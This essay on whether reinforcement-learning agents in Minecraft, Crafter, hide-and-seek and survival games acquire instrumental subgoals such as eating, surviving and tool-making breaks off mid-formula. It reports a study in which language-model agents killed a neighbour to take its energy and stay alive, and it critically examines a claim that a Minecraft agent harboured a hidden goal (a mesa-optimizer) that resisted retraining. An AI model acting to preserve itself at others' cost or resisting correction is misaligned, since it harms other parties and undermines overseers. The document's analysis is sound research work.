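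Food has the same problem, because in Minecraft a meal often benefits the agent only minutes after it eats. If a meal prevents a death that would otherwise come five minutes (6,000 steps) later, the rewards after that point count for about 0.0025 of their size at a discount factor of 0.999, and about 0.00000001 at 0.997. This benefit is much smaller than the errors any critic makes. An agent trained with these settings might well learn to eat when it is hurt and in immediate danger, but it has almost no incentive to stock up on food. Its failure to stock up therefore wouldn't show that it hadn't learned what food does.

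### Eating first or mining first

A simplified case shows when a reward-maximising agent should eat. In it, a starving agent will die at step 100 unless it eats. Eating takes 20 steps and prevents starvation for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for a diamond, the discount factor is 0.99, and nothing else can go wrong.

If the diamond is 80 steps away, going straight for it gives a discounted return of $0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$. Eating first delays the diamond to step 100 and lowers the return to $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The agent should therefore skip the food, even if it starves later, because it will reach the diamond first.

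If the diamond is 150 steps away, an agent that goes straight for it dies on the way and gets no reward. Eating first yields a discounted reward of $0.99^{170} \approx 0.18$, so in this case the agent should eat.

Once the agent has collected the diamond and no reward is left in the episode, neither eating nor staying alive earns it anything. A purely reward-driven agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, and whatever it keeps doing is left over from training. The period after the last reward is therefore a good time to look for a persisting drive.

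Real agents seldom know how far away the diamond is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 80 or 150 steps away, and the agent can't tell which. Mining at once then yields 0.22 on average and eating first yields 0.27, so the best policy is to eat every time. An observer who saw only the episodes with a nearby diamond would see the agent eat when it didn't need to, and might conclude that it valued food for its own sake, when it actually ate in case the diamond was far away. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to give the agent information that makes the meal pointless, such as by putting the diamond in plain view, and see whether it still eats.

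The advantage of eating also shrinks with distance. If the diamond is 1,000 steps away, the agent must still eat first to reach it alive, but the discounted reward for doing so is only $0.99^{1020}$, or about 0.00004. The agent may never learn to eat in that situation even though eating is optimal.

### Getting to the first reward

Value can spread back only from a reward that the agent has reached at least once, and an untrained agent pressing keys at random won't reach a diamond. Using a human player's mouse and keyboard controls, it won't even get wood. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent already facing a tree has to attack for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. If it attacked at random half the time, its chance of doing this would be 1 in $2^{60}$, or roughly 1 in a billion billion. Their longest training runs covered 16.8 billion steps, enough for 280 million attempts,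 so a random agent would have about one chance in four billion of getting a log this way.

Milestone rewards reduce the problem because value has to propagate only from one milestone to the one before, so the agent can learn to make planks before it has ever seen iron. But they don't help an agent that can't reach even the first milestone. When Baker and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network with rewards for logs, planks and everything after them, it earned almost nothing. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. DreamerV3 did learn from scratch, but with an easier interface, in which crafting an item took a single action and breaking a block didn't require holding a key down for a long time.

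The other way past the barrier is to copy human players first. Baker and colleagues hired people to play Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer from video which keys a player pressed. That network labelled some 70,000 hours of online videos, and a second network learned from these to predict what a human player would do next. The second network could already chop trees and craft planks, so reinforcement learning could improve on those skills.

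An agent that learns by copying people picks up more than the skills the researchers need. Baker and colleagues report that their agent hunted wild animals, and picked and ate berries and mushrooms, before it had received any reward. It learned these habits from people, who presumably had their own reasons to eat. If the agent still hunts after training on diamonds, the diamond reward may not be the reason.

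Crafter has no comparable library of human play, so Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) produced a substitute in *CrafterDojo*. They trained two expert agents, one for survival and one for gathering, for 10 billion steps each, and recorded 20,000 episodes. The episodes last 7,887 steps on average, and an agent could hardly survive that long in Crafter without eating regularly. A network that learns to copy these recordings will probably learn to eat, whatever reward it trains on afterwards.

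### Rewards for progress that leave the goal alone

A designer who pays for milestones may change what the agent should do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when extra rewards are harmless. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, to express how promising it looks. Each move from $s$ to the next situation $s'$ then pays an extra

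$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That term depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy with the extra rewards is also the best without them.

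Suppose the potential is 0.5 when the agent has an iron pickaxe and 0 when it doesn't, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent gets a reward of 0.495 for making the pickaxe, a penalty of 0.005 for each step it keeps it, and a penalty of 0.5 when it loses it or the episode ends. The immediate reward can speed up learning a great deal. After discounting, though, the reward and penalties cancel exactly over the whole episode, so the pickaxe increases the agent's total discounted reward only by improving its chance of getting a diamond.

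Milestone rewards given once per episode look similar, but they are never subtracted later. An agent that reaches eleven milestones and dies without a diamond keeps all eleven rewards, and the number of milestones it reaches depends on what it does. If the agent finds an iron pickaxe in a village chest, a wooden pickaxe is no longer useful for getting a diamond. But if the first wooden pickaxe of the episode earns a reward of 1 and the diamond also earns 1, the agent should still stop to make the wooden one. An observer might think the agent had come to value pickaxes for their own sake, though it would only be collecting the reward for making one.

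This difference also determines what we can infer about an agent when it reliably makes a pickaxe. If it was trained with potential-based shaping, it is still making the pickaxe for the diamond, at least if its policy is close to optimal. If it gets a milestone reward for the pickaxe, it has a reason to make one whether or not it ever finds a diamond. Potential-based shaping also lowers the correct value of each situation by exactly that situation's potential, so anyone reading a shaped agent's critic has to correct for this. Without the correction, the pickaxe in the example would appear to be worth 0.5 less than it is.

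### The rewards of three Minecraft agents

VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 all obtained diamonds, and all three trained on rewards for the steps leading up to them. Those rewards differed, which affects what one can conclude from the agents' behaviour.

Baker and colleagues gave VPT the task of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. They estimated how many of each item a player would need and rewarded the agent for each item up to that number. Each kind of wood or stone item earns a total of 1, each kind involving coal 2, and each kind involving iron 4. Each diamond earns 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit on either. The rewards up to and including the iron pickaxe total 24, and the best agent earned about 25 per episode. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding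 rates for human players with the same objective were 57%, 15% and 12%.

Under this reward, the iron pickaxe is hardly an instrumental subgoal. Making it earns a reward of 4 immediately, while a diamond found 10,000 steps later adds only about 0.0001 to the pickaxe's value. The agent must have been quicker than that when it succeeded within ten minutes, but even a diamond found 3,000 steps later adds only 0.13. An agent that got no reward for diamonds would have nearly as much reason to make the pickaxe.

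Baker and colleagues also rewarded items that they expected to be useful. The reward covers coal to fuel a furnace, torches to keep enemies from appearing nearby, and a few more logs than the agent strictly needs. But the agent rarely collected the extra logs, placed the torches or burned the coal. It did learn to use old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron tools, and to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, although neither behavior was rewarded.

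DreamerV3 used a simpler reward. The agent received 1 the first time in an episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, cobblestone, iron ore, an iron ingot, a crafting table, a furnace, a wooden, a stone and an iron pickaxe, and a diamond. It also gained 0.01 for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost, though Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether this addition helped. Episodes ended at death or after 30 minutes. All ten agents they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training the agents found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The agents' average return was 9.1, compared with 5.1 for PPO.

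The health reward is close to potential-based shaping with a potential of 0.01 per heart, but it doesn't multiply the new potential by the discount factor. In effect, the agent gets a small extra reward at each step for being healthy. With ten hearts and a discount factor of 0.997, this extra reward is 0.0003 per step, and its discounted total can never exceed 0.1. Since food restores hearts, DreamerV3 has a slight direct incentive to eat, worth at most a tenth of the reward for a milestone. If a DreamerV3 agent put a lot of effort into getting food, the health reward would explain little of that effort.

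Dreamer 4 never played Minecraft during training. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model to predict the game from 2,541 hours of gameplay that Baker and colleagues had recorded, then trained the agent inside the world model's predictions. The agent trained on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. A label identified the current task, and the agent earned a reward for finishing it. In 60-minute tests, the researchers gave the agent tasks in a fixed order, from mining 10 logs to mining diamonds. It obtained a stone pickaxe in 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%.

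The list helped a lot. Before any reinforcement learning, a version of Dreamer 4 that had copied human play and followed the list made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for a version with the same world model that never received task labels. This compares two imitation-trained agents, so it doesn't measure how much the fully trained agent relied on the list. Still, most of the subgoals that took Dreamer 4 to the diamond came from the people who wrote the list.

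| Step | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks | up to 8, 20 and 16; 1 in total for each kind | 1 for the first of each | a task for each |
| Crafting table, furnace | 1 each | 1 each | tasks for making, placing and opening |
| Wooden and stone pickaxe | 1 each | 1 each | tasks for making and using |
| Stone | up to 11; 1 in total | 1 for the first | a task |
| Coal | up to 5; 2 in total | nothing | a task, not on the test list |
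| Torches | up to 16; 2 in total | nothing | nothing |
| Iron ore, iron ingots | up to 3 of each; 4 in total for each kind | 1 for the first of each | a task for each |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | tasks for making and using |
| Diamond | 8/3 each, no limit | 1 for the first | a task |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 each, no limit | nothing | nothing |
| Health | nothing | 0.01 per heart, gained or lost | nothing |
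| Eating | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Experience points | nothing | nothing | nothing |

### Which behaviours count as evidence

The agent earns a reward for its first pickaxe of each kind in all three cases, so making one isn't evidence that it acquired pickaxe-making as an instrumental subgoal. To count, a behaviour has to help the agent get a later reward without earning one itself. It also shouldn't be something the agent copied from people or was instructed to do in the test.

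DreamerV3's extra materials pass all of these tests. A stone pickaxe takes 3 cobblestones and a furnace takes 8, but only the first cobblestone of an episode earns a reward. An agent that makes both has therefore dug at least ten unrewarded stones that are useful only for crafting. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and the second and third earn no reward. With an average return of 9.1 out of a possible 12 or so, DreamerV3 must have gathered the extra stone in a large share of its episodes, and it had no human play to copy. This is good evidence of instrumental behaviour, the weakest of the four senses. The evidence would be better if Hafner and colleagues had checked whether the agent stops once it has enough, because an agent that habitually dug up every stone in sight would make the same pickaxes.

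Whether an agent replaces its tools would be a similar test. A stone pickaxe wears out after 131 blocks, and neither VPT nor DreamerV3 earns any reward for making a second one. An agent that made a new pickaxe shortly before or after the old one broke, and only if it still had digging to do, would be treating the pickaxe as a means to an end.

VPT's use of wooden pickaxes as fuel is harder to interpret. It was useful and earned no reward, but the agent had first been trained to imitate human players, who may do the same. During reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues also penalised the agent for departing from its original imitative behaviour, so that it wouldn't forget skills it would need later. Without this penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The penalty shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which left it at about 14%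 of its original strength by the end. A human habit that barely reduced the agent's reward could easily have survived.

Dreamer 4 has the same difficulty. Its test instructions include crafting a furnace and then iron ingots, but not placing the furnace or finding fuel, so the agent has to take those steps unprompted, though it had seen people take them. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate for ingots from 27.8% to 39.5%. This shows that reward improved the whole sequence, but not that the agent learned what fuel is for.

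The evidence about food is much thinner. The three papers measure progress in items, and none reports how often the agent ate after reinforcement learning. There are reasons to expect that the agents ate little. VPT's episodes last only ten minutes, and a player who mostly digs barely gets hungry in that time. DreamerV3's episodes can last 30 minutes, and its inputs include the hunger level, but the signal from diamonds alone would be very faint. If eating raised the chance of a diamond from 0.4% to 0.5%, telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 36,000 episodes with food and 36,000 without. DreamerV3's 100 million steps come to fewer than 3,000 full-length episodes, or somewhat more if many ended early. It could learn faster than this suggests, because the earlier milestones also depend on staying alive, and because its world model can learn from any episode,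 with or without a diamond, that health falls after the hunger bar empties. Nobody can tell from the number of diamonds whether it did learn this.

An agent that starts from human play needs to be compared with the copy it started from. If VPT hunted more often after training on diamonds than before, and mainly when it was hungry and still had something to gain, reward would be the natural explanation. If it hunted equally often, the habit probably came from human play. Baker and colleagues released the trained networks and their recordings, so others can make the comparison. Researchers have since used VPT as the starting point for an experiment on collecting items and as the subject of an interpretability study.

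## What agents do when survival and tools are not rewarded

In the Minecraft experiment that comes closest to the question, researchers trained an agent to collect items and gave it no reward for looking after itself. A dead agent collects nothing, so they thought it might learn to stay alive to collect more. The agent collected items well but kept dying.

The researchers started from the agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, though not from the original copy of human play. They took a later version that reinforcement learning had already specialised in making diamond pickaxes, and trained it further with a new reward:

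- 1 point for each common item, such as wood, dirt, cobblestone or sand;
- 5 points for each plank, piece of coal or iron ore;
- 25 points for each rarer material.

Eating, building a shelter and avoiding damage earned nothing. The agent played in ordinary survival worlds with monsters and a normal cycle of day and night. It gathered both common and rare materials, but the researchers report that it never learned to eat or to build a shelter, and that it consistently died when it faced hunger or the dangers of the night. (Unless the game was set to Hard, dying of hunger could only mean that a starving agent couldn't heal after a fall or a fight.)

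### How much this reward favoured staying alive

The reward gave the agent a strong reason to survive, but only over short periods. A log earns 1 point, and a player can turn it into four planks at 5 points each, so every log is worth 21 points. Suppose the agent gets through one log every ten seconds and uses VPT's discount factor of 0.999. Its expected return is then about 105 points, more than it would get for four rare items, and it loses nearly all of that if a zombie kills it in the next second. Preventing a death five minutes away is worth only about 0.26 points.

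Because of discounting, a well-trained collector has almost no reason to eat early or to build a shelter well before dusk, but it should still run from a zombie it can see. Discounting therefore doesn't explain why the collector failed to protect itself once the monsters had arrived.

Perhaps the agent saw too little of the night. Minecraft's monsters come out about eleven minutes after dawn. If an agent starts at dawn, dies within a minute of nightfall and starts again at dawn, it spends over 90% of its training in daylight, when hardly anything attacks it. The researchers had noticed this problem and corrected for it in another agent, which they trained to survive.

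### A second agent, paid to survive

The second agent started from the same specialised version of VPT. Its reward covered exploration and survival:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Entering a new area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Finding a new biome (a type of landscape, such as desert) | 100 |
| Each point of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

The researchers started 70% of the agent's episodes at night. They report that it learned to find its way into unexplored areas, to avoid monsters, drowning and harmful falls, and to behave differently by day and night. They don't list eating among the skills it learned.

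Because this agent lost points directly for damage and death, its caution isn't evidence of an instrumental subgoal. It is more useful as a comparison with the item collector. If the reports are accurate, the same network could learn to avoid monsters, so the collector didn't die from a basic inability to see or dodge them. But the two agents differed in more than the reward for survival. The cautious agent had far more practice at night, and its other reward conflicted much less with fleeing, because running from a zombie also took it into new areas. Nobody can tell from these two runs how much each difference mattered.

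### Whether the subgoal was "effectively unlearnable"

The researchers concluded that some complex behaviours in Minecraft are "effectively unlearnable" by standard reinforcement learning alone. In one passage they say this may be true unless the agent gets demonstrations or a reward split into smaller steps, but in another they say the experiment shows it. The weaker claim is reasonable, but one agent's failure isn't enough to support the stronger one.

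Training was probably much too short. The researchers give a length only for a related experiment, in which they trained the agent for 10,000 steps in each of five phases, with ten copies of the game running at once. If each copy ran for 10,000 steps, a phase came to 83 minutes of play and all five came to half a million steps. Baker and colleagues' longest runs were over 30,000 times that total. If the item collector trained on a scale similar to the related experiment, it may have gone through only a few dozen nights, which is very little experience for learning which of its many actions got it killed.

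The choice of starting network also made the task harder. The original network, trained to copy human play, hunted animals and picked berries, so it already had the beginnings of an eating habit. The researchers instead used a version later trained to get diamond pickaxes, and they suspect that this training had narrowed what it would try. If it never attacked cows, it couldn't learn what eating beef does. Repeating the experiment with the original network would test whether reward for items strengthens the hunting it already did.

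The researchers also published no death rates, survival times or meal counts for either agent, and they did not have time to evaluate the survival agent thoroughly. If the collector lived 10% longer than the network it started from, that would slightly support instrumental convergence, but a description of its typical failures could easily miss the difference.

A simpler game, Craftax-Classic, also provides a counterexample to the strong claim. Ji and colleagues trained agents to keep their options open, and the agents learned to dodge and kill zombies even though they earned no reward for health or for staying alive.

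### The iron sword and the hidden optimizer

In the five-phase experiment, the researchers tried to teach the diamond-pickaxe agent to make an iron sword. They rewarded it for different sword materials in each phase, and each phase started with the network from the previous one. The agent made no meaningful progress, even though an iron sword requires most of the same early steps as a diamond pickaxe. Depending on the settings, it either kept to its old behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering.

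The researchers suggest that the agent contains a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that training has shaped to search for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which may differ from the rewarded one. On their reading, the agent resisted the new reward because it was still pursuing a goal from its earlier training. If they were right, this would be an important finding, because the agent would be pursuing for its own sake something it had first learned as a means. But there are at least three more ordinary explanations.

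First, the training method itself held the agent to its old behaviour, because the researchers, like Baker and colleagues, penalised the network for departing from its previous policy. They varied the strength of this penalty by several orders of magnitude. A strong penalty keeps an agent close to its old policy, while a weak one can let it lose its old skills before it has learned new ones, so that it wanders. They saw both outcomes, and both can occur without the network having any goals.

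Second, the agent had little chance to discover the new rewards. Human players need a median of 6,540 steps to get iron ore, according to figures Park and colleagues took from the VPT work. At human speed, each of the ten copies would have reached iron about once in a 10,000-step phase. This also explains why the survival agent improved while the sword agent did not, a contrast the researchers found striking. A player walking through fresh terrain enters a new 4 by 4 area about once a second, so the survival agent got useful feedback almost continuously.

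Third, the penalties may have encouraged the agent to die. It lost 0.1 points per step and 50 points for dying, so the penalty for death equaled that for 500 unrewarded steps, or 25 seconds of play (about 35 seconds with a discount factor of 0.999). If death ends the episode, as it normally does in this kind of training, an agent that couldn't yet make the required item would lose fewer points by dying at once than by trying for a minute and failing.

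If someone blocked the agent's usual route, a mesa-optimizer, which searches for ways to reach an inner goal, should find another route, while an agent with a fixed habit should keep trying the old one. The researchers didn't run such a test. Until someone does, the agent's persistence is weak evidence for a hidden goal, because a habit could also explain it.

### What a death penalty changed in Crafter

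A clean experiment would train the same agent with and without a reward for survival, changing nothing else. Park and colleagues came close to this in Crafter while producing the expert agents whose play they recorded.

Both experts earned Crafter's standard reward and lost 10 points if they died, a severe penalty when all 22 achievements together are worth 22. The discount factor was 0.99, so a death 100 steps away still counted for 3.7 points, more than any three achievements. The gathering expert also earned 0.1 for each item it added to its inventory and lost 0.1 for each item it used up by placing it. Without the placement penalty, it could have collected reward forever by repeatedly putting down a stone and picking it up.

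The experts learned several ways to protect themselves that no achievement requires. When its energy was low, an expert built a shelter on the water, where it could sleep out of reach of the zombies that appear on grass at night. It sidestepped arrows or put a stone in their way, and sometimes waited beside the stone until it was safe. It also crossed water by placing stones and then removing them. Park and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with examples but don't say how often they occurred.

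The shelters were instrumental in the sense that the agent was rewarded for staying alive and had to discover that walls help. But survival was no longer an instrumental subgoal, because the designers had assigned 10 points to it. The cave that Hafner's agent dug and sealed at night is a better example of survival as an instrumental subgoal, because that agent trained on the standard reward with no separate penalty for death.

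Park and colleagues added the penalty because of what happened without it. An expert trained on the standard reward alone let its episodes end early once there were no more achievements to unlock. They measured the effect by training networks to imitate each kind of expert. The imitators saw roughly equal amounts of play, and each then played 100 episodes:

| Reward of the expert that the network copied | Crafter score | Steps per episode | Extra tools made per episode |
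|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 77.7 | 324 | 0.2 |
| Standard reward and death penalty | 97.8 | 7,191 | 7.6 |
| Standard reward, death penalty and 0.1 per item | 94.2 | 5,398 | 39.5 |

The Crafter score is a kind of average of the success rates on the 22 achievements, with a maximum of 100. "Extra tools" are tools an agent makes after its first of each kind.

If the expert trained on the standard reward stopped protecting itself after its last achievement, then it had protected itself only as a means to earn achievements, as a purely reward-driven agent should. The small reward for health apparently wasn't enough to make it continue.

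The low score of 77.7 in the first row suggests that many of that network's episodes ended with achievements still outstanding. If the expert it copied had always finished the list before dying, the network should have unlocked nearly everything, as the other two did. Some of the early deaths were therefore probably failures to survive. Park and colleagues note that longer survival helps an expert with slow achievements, such as finding diamonds or waiting for crops to ripen. It is also unclear whether the expert sought death or merely stopped avoiding it, and the figures come from imitators, which may die through mistakes that the expert wouldn't have made.

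The last column shows how easily a reward leads an agent to make tools for their own sake. Tools in Crafter never wear out, so a second stone pickaxe is useless. The imitator of the gathering expert made a useless tool about every 137 steps, because each had earned the expert 0.1 points. The imitator of the survival expert made one about every 950 steps, although that expert had earned nothing for them. Making these tools wasted only a few spare pieces of wood, so training gave little incentive to stop.

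Park and colleagues also compared survival experts at different stages of training. Networks that copied an expert trained for 500 million steps lasted 436 steps per episode. The figure rose to 5,527 when the expert had trained for a billion steps, and to 7,191 when it had trained for 10 billion. Even in a simple two-dimensional game with a heavy penalty for dying, an agent needed more than 500 million steps to learn to stay alive for long. Failure to survive after half a million steps in Minecraft, with no such penalty, is therefore weak evidence that agents can't learn to survive.

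### Boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek

The clearest positive result on tools comes from older work on a different kind of game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The game began with a preparation phase, in which the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. At each step after that, every hider earned +1 if the seekers could see none of the hiders and −1 if they could see any, and the seekers earned the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. OpenAI stresses in its own account of the work that agents earned nothing for touching an object.

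At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to move boxes during the preparation phase and lock them in place to form a shelter. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, so the hiders learned to put the ramps out of the seekers' reach before the chase began. Reaching this last stage took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps.

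Boxes matter in this game only because they affect who sees whom, and moving them during the preparation phase earned no reward. The hiders learned from scratch with PPO, so they had no human play to copy. This is very strong evidence of instrumental behaviour, and it shows that reward for a distant effect can teach agents to use tools without milestone rewards.

However, moving a box in hide-and-seek affects reward much sooner than eating a meal does in Minecraft. The totals imply about 240 steps per episode, so even a box moved at the start affects the agent's reward within that time. The opposing team also posed gradually harder problems. For example, hiders had no use for locking ramps until seekers had learned to climb them. A Minecraft agent has no opponent that improves along with it, and nights are as dangerous at the start as they are later.

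OpenAI also compared these agents with others rewarded for bringing about situations they had seldom seen. Those agents moved objects such as boxes around without much apparent purpose, but they didn't build shelters.

The evidence favours the view that the hiders learned instrumental behaviour rather than general subgoals. OpenAI gave hide-and-seek agents new tasks to test whether their skills would carry over. The agents did better than untrained ones on many of these tasks, but not by a large margin, even though they had clearly learned to move objects precisely. OpenAI thinks their skills were too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily. An agent with a general subgoal such as "put this box there" should have been able to apply it more easily to a new task, though limited transfer can't prove that no such subgoal existed.

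To learn to defend against ramps, the agents needed a large batch size (the amount of play that goes into each update) as well as long training. At the two smallest batch sizes that OpenAI reports, 8,000 and 16,000, they never learned to do it in the time allowed. A researcher who had tried only those settings might have concluded that agents can't learn this defense from reward alone.

### Language models that avoid dying

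Language models are now the most capable agents in some survival worlds, and several of them look after themselves without being rewarded for it. A language model first learns to predict human text. It can then play a game if a program describes the situation in words and carries out the action the model chooses. Unlike the agents discussed so far, it starts the game having already learned that hungry creatures need food.

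Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a 30 by 30 grid, in a world modelled on the classic simulation Sugarscape. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. A food source supplies 50. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions gave no goal but explained that agents without energy "die and are removed from the world".

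When food was plentiful, the agents foraged. In a separate experiment, copies of GPT-4o-mini reproduced until their population was growing exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami then ran two harsher tests. In one, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In the other, an agent had to fetch a treasure within 20 steps, either along a safe path or through a poison zone that it was told would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome.

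| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, when told it was a game | Shared energy | Did the task, safe path | Did the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
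| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of genuine survival instincts and suggest that attack rates are highest in the strongest models. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both crossed the poison every time, so the results don't support a general rule. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the averages and spreads reported for sharing fit six trials per condition. Assuming six trials, GPT-4o attacked in five without the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" and in one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

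If that difference is real, it counts against a survival instinct. An agent trying to stay alive had the same reasons to attack with or without the sentence, which changed nothing about energy, food or death but made the text resemble a different kind of story. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. A model that continues a desperate situation as a human author might would produce the same attacks.

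The poison test is also ambiguous. An agent that believed the warning could reasonably expect to die before it reached the treasure, so refusing to enter might show only that it thought the task was impossible. In the test with two starving agents, the agents had no assigned task, so neither staying alive nor attacking could be a means to completing one.

More recent models did well in a richer world. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 14 language models play in a shared online survival game for seven hours. Each model played through the same general-purpose coding program, so it could act step by step or write scripts to play for it. Eleven kept their food and energy above zero at least 85% of the time. Every model that ran out of food recovered by foraging and eating, and GPT-6 Astra never ran out. Ten sowed, harvested and cooked, though none cooked more than one kind of meal.

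The agents were less thorough about equipment. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of the five equipment slots, and most of those that entered dungeons got no further than the first floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, made eight kinds of gear, reached the fifth floor and defeated two bosses. This looks like a clear case of getting tools first because they help later, but it comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues say repeated runs are needed to establish how much the results vary.

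The agents also had plenty of guidance. Lin and colleagues instructed each one to read the game's public guide, and the game opened with ten introductory lessons in skills such as foraging and basic crafting. Progress counters then showed players how far they had got with an activity. These counters seem to have influenced what the agents did. Five agents built a complete house of 37 pieces. The guide also described a door lock, made from two pieces of wood and one stone, but the house counter didn't include it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turned to other things when the counter reached 37 and left their doors without a lock.

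Neither study shows whether reward for one thing teaches an agent to pursue another, because the models weren't trained on reward in these worlds. Lin and colleagues scored survival, but only to compare the agents. These agents could eat because of the human text they learned from, the guide, or the reinforcement learning on other tasks that current models go through before release. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would have to train a language model in such a game with reward for something like collecting stone, withhold the advice about food, and check whether it ate more reliably after training than before.

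## What a trained agent's value estimates say about food, water and tools

Most of the experiments so far recorded what agents did, but behavior alone can't distinguish a learned value for food from a habit of hitting cows. The critic of an agent trained with PPO is a second source of evidence. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed single items in a trained critic's input and recorded how its value estimate changed.

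They trained the agent in Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, with the standard reward for achievements and health. They studied the network after 10 billion steps, when further training had begun to bring smaller gains. Matthews and colleagues equate a billion steps with over six years of non-stop human play, so 10 billion steps is more than 60 years. The agent received the scene as a list of numbers, had no memory of earlier steps and used a discount factor of 0.99.

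The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked five of the achievements, at different points in training.

| Achievement | 10 million steps | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a cow | 92.3 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 20.9 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
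| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a grown plant | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

(The last two columns rest on few episodes, as their percentages fit samples of 59 and 36.) Surprisingly, this agent ate the grown plant about half the time, while Matthews and colleagues' agents almost never ate one after a billion steps. This agent had a hundred times as much practice, so discounting had made eating the plant hard to learn but not impossible.

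Naderi and colleagues then froze the network trained for 10 billion steps and ran it for 10,000 test episodes. Half of the episodes lasted no more than 632 steps. Only five reached the limit of 10,000 steps, so nearly every episode ended with the agent's death. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of the episodes.

### Changing one item at a time

In ordinary play, a critic's estimate might rise near cows only because cows live on grass, and an agent on grass may be early in its episode, with most of its rewards still to come. A *counterfactual edit* rules out this explanation. The researcher deletes the cow from a recorded situation, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the critic on both versions. Any difference between the estimates must come from the cow.

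To turn this into a test, Naderi and colleagues made several edited versions of each recorded state and used the rules of the game to predict which version should get the highest estimate. They counted the states in which the critic's estimates matched the whole prediction. The last column below shows the calculated rate at which random estimates would have matched.

| Test | Prediction | States | Matched | By chance |
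|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The estimate is highest with both a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe in hand | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | The same, for iron ore and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | A ripe plant gives a higher estimate than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Water | Water in view adds most when drink and health are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| Cow | A cow in view adds most when food and health are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |
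| Inventory | A late-game inventory gives a lower estimate than an early one, in both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

The sampling error on each of these rates is below one percentage point, but it applies only to this network. All 10,000 episodes came from a single training run, and nobody knows how much the rates would vary across runs.

### Water and cows

For the water test, Naderi and colleagues took a moment from each episode five steps before the agent's drink level rose, with water in view. The cow test used moments five steps before the agent ate a cow. They set health to 2 or 9 and the relevant level (drink or food) to 0 or 9, and either left the water or cows in the scene or removed them. This gave eight versions of each state. The amount that a resource adds to the estimate at health $h$ and level $r$ is

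$$\Delta(h, r) = V(h, r, \text{with resource}) - V(h, r, \text{without resource})$$

and the prediction was that

$$\Delta(2,0) > \max\{0,\ \Delta(2,9),\ \Delta(9,0),\ \Delta(9,9)\}$$

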